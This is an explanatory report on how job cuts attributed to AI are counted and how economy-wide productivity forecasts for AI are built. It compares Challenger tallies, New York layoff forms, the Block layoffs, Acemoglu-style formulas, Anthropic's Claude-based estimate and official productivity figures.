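Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs, publishes the best-known US count of job cuts attributed to AI. It adds up the cuts employers announce and sorts them by the reason employers give. 中财网's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, puts Challenger's count for January to November 2026 at 142,393 cuts, 160% more than in the same months of 2025. The total since Challenger began tracking the category in 2023 is 214,218.

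Employers attributed 21% of all announced cuts in those 11 months to AI, up from under 5% a year earlier. Part of that rise comes from a fall in other cuts. Employers announced 692,510 cuts in all, 41% fewer than in the same period of 2025 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been about 12%.

The monthly count of job cuts attributed to AI changes far more than the technology does, going from a record 38,579 in May to 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November. A few large announcements can cause such swings. In November, the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble announced that it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, partly through automation. Challenger counted 16,807 cuts at consumer products companies that month and 15,790 in Ohio, where Procter & Gamble is based. Procter & Gamble's plan for the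 next four years may therefore account for most of November's AI total.

The label also covers different causes. An employer may mean that AI already does the work, that managers expect it to, or that the company needs the money for AI. According to Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said in April that even where AI does not take over a job, the money for that job goes to AI. A company that lays off recruiters to pay for computing power can truthfully give AI as the reason, even if no AI does any recruiting.

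Lichtenberg notes that the count of layoffs attributed to AI also leaves out hiring freezes, vacancies that companies never advertise and teams that shrink as people leave. The count might miss Block's November cuts too, if the company never publicly gives AI as the reason.

### Asking employers on an official form

New York State requires companies planning large layoffs to notify it in advance, and since March 2025 they have had to say on the form whether "technological innovation or automation" is a reason. Those that answer yes must name the technology. By early 2026, about 160 companies had filed notices with the new question, and none had answered yes. These companies included Amazon, whose chief executive had told staff in 2025 that he expected AI to shrink its corporate workforce.

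Mentioning AI in a letter to shareholders makes a layoff sound like progress, but mentioning it on a government form brings no benefit and may attract questions from politicians and unions. The form's question about automation is also narrow, so a company that cuts jobs to pay for AI, or because it expects AI to improve, could truthfully answer no. Therefore, neither New York's zero nor Challenger's 142,393 measures AI's true effect.

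In November 2025, Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a federal bill that would require more detailed reporting. Each quarter, listed companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many vacancies they had left unfilled. The bill will lapse unless it passes before the new Congress begins in January 2027.

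Reporting unfilled vacancies would fill a large gap in the present counts. But companies would still decide which layoffs were substantially due to AI, and would not have to estimate how many people they would have employed without it. Their answers would be harder to distort if they were asked for facts that officials could check, such as the number of jobs cut in each occupation and the date an AI system took over the work.

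### Evidence that would separate the readings

**Was AI doing the work?** A company should be able to match the jobs it cut to tasks in its AI system's logs. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that Challenger and the labour-market data firm Lightcast also think a plan for AI-related cuts must name the work that AI changes. The size of the cut should also match the productivity gain. If each engineer ships 40% more code, a company can ship the same amount with 29% fewer engineers (1 − 1/1.4), or with a smaller cut if engineers spend part of their time on other work. Block cut about 40% of its whole workforce. Its 2.5-fold productivity figure would justify a larger cut, but it dates from after the layoffs, and neither productivity figure covers support, risk or marketing staff.

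Block had only partly deployed its AI automation when it cut jobs. Goose was already in wide use, but Ahuja told investors in her prepared remarks that only some automation projects were "nearly fully rolled out", while others were "earlier in their maturity". Cuts tied to the less mature projects were a bet on future AI. Such bets seem common. Thomas Davenport and Laks Srinivasan surveyed about 1,000 executives in December 2025 for Harvard Business Review and found that 60% had reduced staff in anticipation of AI, while only 2% had made large cuts because of AI they had already introduced.

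A fall in output or quality would suggest that Block still needed the people it laid off. Useful measures include outages, fraud losses, how long customers wait for help and how many hours the remaining staff work. Good results can rule out a reckless cut, but they don't show that AI replaced anybody, because output would also hold if the departed staff had been surplus.

Comparing Block's job cuts with those at similar firms without AI comes closest to separating the effect of AI from that of overhiring. An analyst could sort payments companies by how fast they hired during the pandemic and whether they had deployed AI before cutting jobs.

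| Average share of jobs cut | AI deployed | No AI |
|---|---|---|
| Hired fast | 30% | 25% |
| Hired slowly | 10% | 5% |

In the table, companies with AI made cuts five percentage points larger than companies without it, whether or not they had hired fast, while fast hiring added 20 points with or without AI. A fast-hiring company that blamed AI for its whole 30% cut would be exaggerating, though AI might well account for a sixth of it. The analyst would still have to check whether the companies with AI were also under the most pressure from shareholders.

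Block's industry appears to have been cutting jobs heavily, based on Challenger's figures. Financial technology companies announced 15,034 cuts from January to November, up 254% from a year earlier. If that total includes Block's 4,000 cuts, it would still have more than doubled without them. But many of those companies use AI too, so they cannot serve as a comparison group.

Nobody appears to have published a study that applies all four tests to Block. The Danish study by Bonin and colleagues comes closest to applying the fourth test to a whole economy, but the job shortfall it found at AI adopters came from reduced hiring rather than layoffs. In the United States, Lichtenberg reports, Goldman Sachs economists found weaker job growth outside manufacturing and higher unemployment in industries that had adopted more AI. They estimated in June that AI was reducing employment by about 11,000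 jobs a month in the industries it affects. This is a net estimate, so it could be right even if many companies wrongly blamed AI for layoffs, because others were quietly leaving jobs unfilled.

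## Economic forecasts: what happens when inflated claims become inputs

Economists forecast AI's effect on a whole economy from narrower estimates, such as how much AI saves on a task and how many companies use it. Some of these estimates come from controlled experiments, and others from surveys or companies that sell AI. If one estimate is too high, the forecast will be too high as well, and readers cannot detect the error from the final percentage alone.

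### Multiplying tasks by savings

The usual method comes from Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*:

Gain in total factor productivity = share of tasks affected × average cost saving

The economy-wide gain from making a task cheaper depends on that task's share of the economy's costs. If AI cuts the cost of some tasks by 10%, and those tasks account for 5% of all costs, the economy can produce the same output for 0.5% less, or about 0.5% more output with the same labour and capital.

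Acemoglu estimated that AI could do about 20% of tasks and that companies would find it profitable to use it for 23% of those within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. He estimated that AI would cut labour costs on those tasks by 27%. Labour makes up about 57% of their cost, so the total saving is about 15%. Multiplying 4.6% by 15% gives a productivity gain of about 0.7% over the whole decade. He thought even this might be too high, because the early experiments had tested tasks that are easy to learn. Including harder tasks lowers his estimate to a little over 0.5%.

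Suppose a forecaster assumes that AI could do 20% of tasks, that companies adopt it for 25% of those, and that it saves 15% of the cost. The gain is 20% × 25% × 15%, or 0.75%. If the 15% came from companies that overstated their savings, and the true saving is 5%, the gain is 0.25%. In the United States, the difference would be worth more than $150 billion a year. Errors in the inputs multiply, so if companies also adopt AI for half as many tasks as assumed, the gain falls to 0.125%, a sixth of the original forecast.

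### Larger forecasts from the same formula

*The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* (Arnon, 2025) uses Acemoglu's formula to forecast a gain of 1.5% by 2035 and 3.7% by 2075. Arnon wrote it for the Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania. Much of the difference from Acemoglu's forecast comes from the definition of an exposed task. Acemoglu counted only tasks that AI could do at least 90% of, while Arnon also counted those it could do 50% to 90% of, which doubled the exposed share to 40%. Arnon also expected the labour saving to rise from 25% to 40% as AI improves.

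Both economists took the 23% adoption share from a study of computer vision, which estimated how many image-recognition tasks would be worth automating. Chatbots usually need much less set-up than a custom vision system, so 23% may well be too low.

*Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) projects a productivity gain of about 20% over ten years. Based on experiments with consultants, data analysts and managers, it estimates that each year of progress in AI models cuts the time a task takes by 8%, and it projects an average productivity boost of 175%. It then multiplies that boost by the share of tasks AI could do (20%) and by labour's share of costs (57%).

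That calculation leaves out Acemoglu's adoption share, so it assumes that companies use AI for every task AI could do. It also uses a productivity boost in place of the formula's saving, which can never exceed 100%. A worker who produces 175% more per hour needs 64% less time per task. A 64% saving lowers the forecast to about 7%, and including Acemoglu's 23% adoption share lowers it further, to 1.7%. The gain could be somewhat larger if companies did more of the tasks that had become cheaper.

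Anthropic, which sells the AI model Claude, based its forecast on 100,000 conversations between Claude and its users. It had Claude estimate how long each task took with AI and how long it would have taken without. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. Anthropic calculated that if every American company adopted AI over ten years, labour productivity would grow by an extra 1.8% a year and total factor productivity by an extra 1.1%.

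| Forecast | Tasks exposed | Share of those adopted | Labour saving | Gain in total factor productivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% over ten years |
| Arnon | 40% | 23%, rising later | 25%, rising to 40% | 1.5% by 2035 |
| Anthropic | Tasks seen in Claude conversations | All | About 80% | About 11% over ten years |
| *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* | 20% | All | 175% productivity boost | About 20% over ten years |

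The largest forecast is nearly 30 times the smallest, although all four use versions of the same formula.

### How company claims can enter a forecast

Anthropic's forecast is the clearest example of a seller's own figure becoming an input, because Anthropic's product, Claude, estimated how much time it saves. Anthropic is open about this and does not present the result as a prediction. It also tested Claude's estimates on 1,000 software tasks with recorded completion times. Claude's estimates had a correlation of 0.44 with the real times, compared with 0.50 for the developers' own estimates. But that test covers only how long people take on a task, not the time they spend checking and correcting Claude's answer after the conversation ends, which Anthropic could not observe. In January 2026 Anthropic adjusted the forecast for tasks at which Claude fails, which reduced the forecast extra growth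 in labour productivity from 1.8 to about 1.0 percentage points a year.

Acemoglu and Arnon took their figures from studies rather than company announcements. Acemoglu's 27% is the average of two experimental results, a 40% saving in a writing task and the 14% gain that Brynjolfsson and colleagues first reported for support agents. Arnon's 25% is based on seven studies. The largest gain among them, 56%, comes from a randomised trial of GitHub Copilot. Most of the researchers on that trial worked for Microsoft or GitHub, which sell Copilot. The trial's design was sound, but companies are more likely to run and publish trials of tasks that suit their product.

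Arnon's seven studies also include one in which help with writing a résumé made job seekers 8% more likely to be hired, which is not a cost saving. All seven report gains. Arnon's average leaves out METR's first trial, which had come out two months earlier and found that AI slowed developers down by 19%. Including it would have lowered the average from about 25% to about 20%. The tools tested in all eight studies are now out of date.

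The formula also assumes that companies put the saved time to use. The Economist's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* points out that some estimates treat all saved time as productive. Among the Korean workers Suh and Oh surveyed, time saved had almost no correlation with output.

**Surveys as adoption rates.** The US Census Bureau put AI adoption among American firms at 18%, while *Will AI Investments Pay Off?* (Wells, 2026) cites a Stanford University figure of 78% for businesses in 2024. In the example above, 18% adoption gives a gain of 0.54%, and 78% gives 2.3%. Neither rate belongs in the formula, because a firm that uses AI for only one task in a hundred still counts as an adopter in a survey. Arnon used a survey in which 26% of workers used generative AI at work in late 2024, but only to judge how fast AI is spreading compared with earlier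 technologies such as the personal computer.

A forecaster who added up the AI revenue of software firms, model developers and cloud companies would count some of the same money two or three times. If they used the total to measure demand, they would overestimate how many data centres the world needs. Nobody appears to have traced a published productivity forecast to this mistake.

**Share prices as expectations.** Seven companies account for about two-fifths of the rise in the value of listed US companies since ChatGPT's launch (Furman, 2026, *The AI Boom's Two Engines*). Investors learn about AI partly from managers, so these prices are not an independent estimate of what AI will do for the economy. Li found that share prices rise slightly when managers talk more about AI. A forecaster who cites both the managers' claims and the share price may be counting the same evidence twice. A high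 price can also mean that investors expect a few companies to take profits from others, which would not make the economy more productive.

Some economists use AI share prices as an input when estimating consumer spending. Goldman Sachs estimates that gains in AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to growth in US consumer spending over the past year, worth 0.25% of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI’s boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says*). People who feel richer spend more, whether or not the claims that raised the share price were true. An inflated claim can therefore add to economic growth until the share price falls.

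Banks, consultancies and governments often publish forecasts without disclosing all the inputs, so outsiders cannot tell whether inflated company claims affect the results. A forecaster can fix this by listing the source of every input and showing how the forecast changes if the assumed rate of savings from AI is halved.

### Optimism and investment

In May 2026, the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco published a forecast by Kalyani and Li that openly uses what managers say. They measured how positive listed companies were about AI. For each earnings call, they took the number of positive words in sentences about AI, subtracted the number of negative ones, and divided by the number of sentences in the whole call. Almost 25% of companies counted as positive by the third quarter of 2025, up from near zero in 2016.

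Capital spending by these companies grew 11% in 2025, and the largest of them contributed 10 of the 11 percentage points. Most of that came from Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta.

Kalyani and Li concluded that AI would probably keep adding to investment growth in 2026, partly because the largest companies were optimistic about demand. Managers' statements are a reasonable input to this forecast because managers decide how much their companies invest. The forecast has held up so far. Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that business investment grew at an annual rate of 12.7% in the third quarter of 2026, and investment in computers and related equipment grew at 37.4%.

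Managers know much less about what their customers will want in five years. Kalyani and Li write that if demand for AI falls short of the optimistic forecasts, a small group of large companies will bear most of the cost. The investment would still have happened, so a correct forecast of AI spending is little evidence of whether the spending will pay off.

### Seven companies and the other 493

In October 2026 Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, compared the results of the largest technology companies with those of the rest of the S&P 500. Profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were rising at Nvidia, Tesla, Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet, Apple and Meta. Both were flat for the other 493 companies, according to TechSpot's *The AI boom is happening at seven companies* (2026). Apollo's *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector* calls this "zero financial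 payoff" outside technology.

The comparison is good evidence against claims that AI has already produced large gains at most large companies. If AI had raised revenue per worker by 10% at most of them, or lifted their margins by several points, the averages for the 493 would probably have risen too. A forecaster who had assumed gains that large by now would have to explain why they don't appear in the averages.

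A flat line in revenue per worker cannot show that AI has had no effect. Suppose 50 of the 493 companies increased revenue per worker by 5% because of AI, and the rest gained nothing. If the companies are of similar size, the average would rise by only about 0.5%, which is easy to miss among changes in prices, tariffs and consumer demand. The finance chiefs' answers about revenue and jobs implied a gain of about that size for 2025. The line also doesn't show what would have happened without AI, a limitation of any before-and-after comparison.

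The rise at the other seven doesn't show that AI made their workers more productive either. Nvidia earns more per worker because other companies are buying its chips, and it would even if its own staff never used AI. The comparison mostly separates companies that sell AI, or the equipment for it, from companies that buy it. Buyers' spending on AI becomes sellers' revenue, and a buyer's margin could stay flat because its gains from AI only cover that spending. Competition can also keep margins flat when every company in an industry becomes more efficient.

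A better test would compare heavy and light users of AI among the 493, before and after they adopted it. The closest result comes from Rice and Guerrini's larger group of listed companies, where revenue per employee has probably grown faster at adopters than at similar firms since late 2022.

Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, expects AI investment to "ultimately pay off" in higher productivity and profits across the economy, although he thinks its boost to growth will peak in late 2026 or early 2027, Lichtenberg reports. Slok, by contrast, doubts that ordinary companies can turn cheap AI into higher margins, because in business "intelligence is mostly judgment". The flat line is consistent with both forecasts, and also with Acemoglu's, which implies a gain of less than 0.1% a year.

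### Why building data centres is not productivity

AI has clearly changed the US economy in one respect. Companies are spending about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. The Harvard economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that this spending had raised GDP by only about 0.3%.

Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to compare the actual path of GDP with one in which this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. By the third quarter of 2026, the spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP. He assumed that imports made up 75% of the extra spending, including about 90% of the computers. GDP measures what a country produces, so if a company buys $100 million of equipment and imports $75 million of it, only $25 million adds to GDP. Subtracting imports from the extra spending leaves about 0.3% of GDP. The model also accounts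 for higher interest rates, which hold back other kinds of building. Adding the effect of the rise in AI share prices brings the total to about 0.6%.

A much larger figure circulated a year earlier, when Furman calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of GDP growth in the first half of 2025, despite being only 4% of GDP. He warned that the economy would probably still have grown without the AI boom, because interest rates and electricity prices would have been lower and other sectors would have grown more (Fortune, 2025). The 92% is a share of recorded growth and, like Calder's 12% rise in revenue, is not a comparison with what would have happened otherwise.

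Other estimates of the boom's effect differ partly because they cover different spending. Panday and Gruenwald, economists at S&P Global, found that US GDP was about 0.5% larger by mid-2025 than it would have been if investment had followed its earlier trend. They included spending on software, research and power construction as well as data centres.

None of these figures measures productivity. A data centre adds to GDP while workers are building it, even if nobody ever uses it, so the building boom doesn't prove that AI works. A data centre raises productivity only if companies later use it to produce more per hour of work. Furman left that benefit out of his simulation, so the 0.3% is not evidence that AI has made workers more or less productive.

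The boom could also reverse. In Furman's simulation, if the building stopped and AI shares lost their gains, growth would be lower by about half a percentage point in the first year and a quarter of a point in the second, which would not be enough to cause a recession.

### When forecasters discount too much

A forecaster who marks down every claim because some companies exaggerate can be as wrong as one who believes them all. Suppose ten companies each report that AI saves 15% of their costs. Five are right, but the other five save only 5%. The true average is 10%, which gives a gain of 0.5% with the adoption figures used earlier. Believing all ten gives 0.75%, and treating all ten as exaggerators gives 0.25%, so both forecasts are off by 0.25 percentage points. It is better to give more weight to the companies with a comparison group.

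Economists have been too sceptical before. In 1998 Paul Krugman predicted that by 2005 it would be clear that the internet's effect on the economy had been no greater than the fax machine's. Smith (2026) notes in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the United States was already in a productivity boom driven by information technology when Krugman made this prediction, and that later studies found large benefits to consumers from online shopping and fast internet access. Krugman's mistake shows how hard an effect can be to recognise while it is happening, though it does not mean that sceptics are wrong about AI.

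The benefits of new technologies often take a long time to appear. Rinehart (2026) told a US Senate committee that American factories did not finish switching to electric power until the 1940s, decades after the first power stations opened. Owners had to redesign their factories around electric motors before they got most of the benefit. Syverson (2026) thinks AI is plausibly a technology of the same kind, with uses throughout the economy. If AI follows a similar J-curve, with most of the gains arriving late, a forecast based on today's results would be too low.

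Some benefits never appear in GDP. If someone asks a free chatbot a tax question instead of paying an accountant $200, GDP may fall by $200 even though that person is better off. If a doctor uses AI to write clearer letters to patients, the clinic's recorded output stays the same.

AI revenue can also understate how much AI people use. Suppose the price of having AI read a document falls by 80% in a year, and customers have it read five times as many. The supplier then does five times the work for the same revenue. The newsletter Import AI quotes researchers who argue that this is happening across the industry, with prices for a given level of AI capability falling almost as fast as output rises.

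Gains that companies pass to customers are easier to detect. They do not appear in profit margins, but national statistics adjust output for price changes, so these gains should still raise measured productivity if the price indexes are accurate. Official productivity figures can therefore show a gain that Apollo's comparison would miss.

### AI in the official productivity figures

Labour productivity in US businesses outside farming rose at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). It rose 2.1% over the full year to that quarter, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, so the previous three quarters must have averaged only about 1.6% at an annual rate. The 2.1% rise equals the average since 1947 and is slightly above the 1.8% average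 since 2019. Manufacturing productivity rose at a rate of just 0.3% in the quarter. The official release gave no reasons for any of these changes.

The dispute over AI's part in the figures began in February, when the government cut its estimate of the number of jobs the US economy added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer people produced the same output, productivity was higher, and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in the Financial Times that the AI productivity take-off was "finally visible". Fortune (2026) reports that Slok saw no sign of AI in the data on employment, productivity or inflation. Alex Imas, another economist, had thought that gains in individual tasks were not yet reaching the national statistics, but he changed his mind in March because of the upward revision to productivity, as he explains in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*.

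The downward jobs revision is weaker evidence of AI productivity gains than it may seem. Removing about 400,000 jobs from a workforce of roughly 160 million raises output per worker by about 0.25%, regardless of why those jobs did not exist. Employers may have hired less because of AI, tariffs, or a shortage of workers.

Differences between industries are more informative, because AI should raise productivity most where companies use it most. In *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?*, a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, Cakir Melek and Miller (2026) found that industries with higher AI adoption had faster productivity growth. But a small group of industries accounted for most of the rise in national productivity since late 2022, and AI adoption explained little of that rise. Carollo and colleagues also give AI little credit so far, but expect it to have large and lasting effects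 eventually. Furman sees signs of a gain from AI if "you squint", but calls them debatable and not large.

Productivity also rises in a boom even when technology doesn't improve, because staff who were waiting for customers become busy. Slok therefore cites a San Francisco Fed measure of total factor productivity that adjusts for how hard companies are using their workers and equipment, and he finds no AI lift there either. Fortune (2026) reports that researchers at the San Francisco Fed think the present may resemble the mid-1990s, when a productivity boom had begun but became clear only in retrospect.

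Official productivity figures are too noisy to test the smaller forecasts yet. Arnon expects AI to add 0.09 percentage points to annual growth in 2027, while the reported rate can change by two points from one quarter to the next. Large forecasts are easier to test. Anthropic's original calculation has AI adding 1.8 points a year. Added to the average since 2019, that would bring productivity growth to about 3.6% a year. Productivity grew at that rate this summer, but for only one quarter, and the calculation assumes that growth would continue for a decade.
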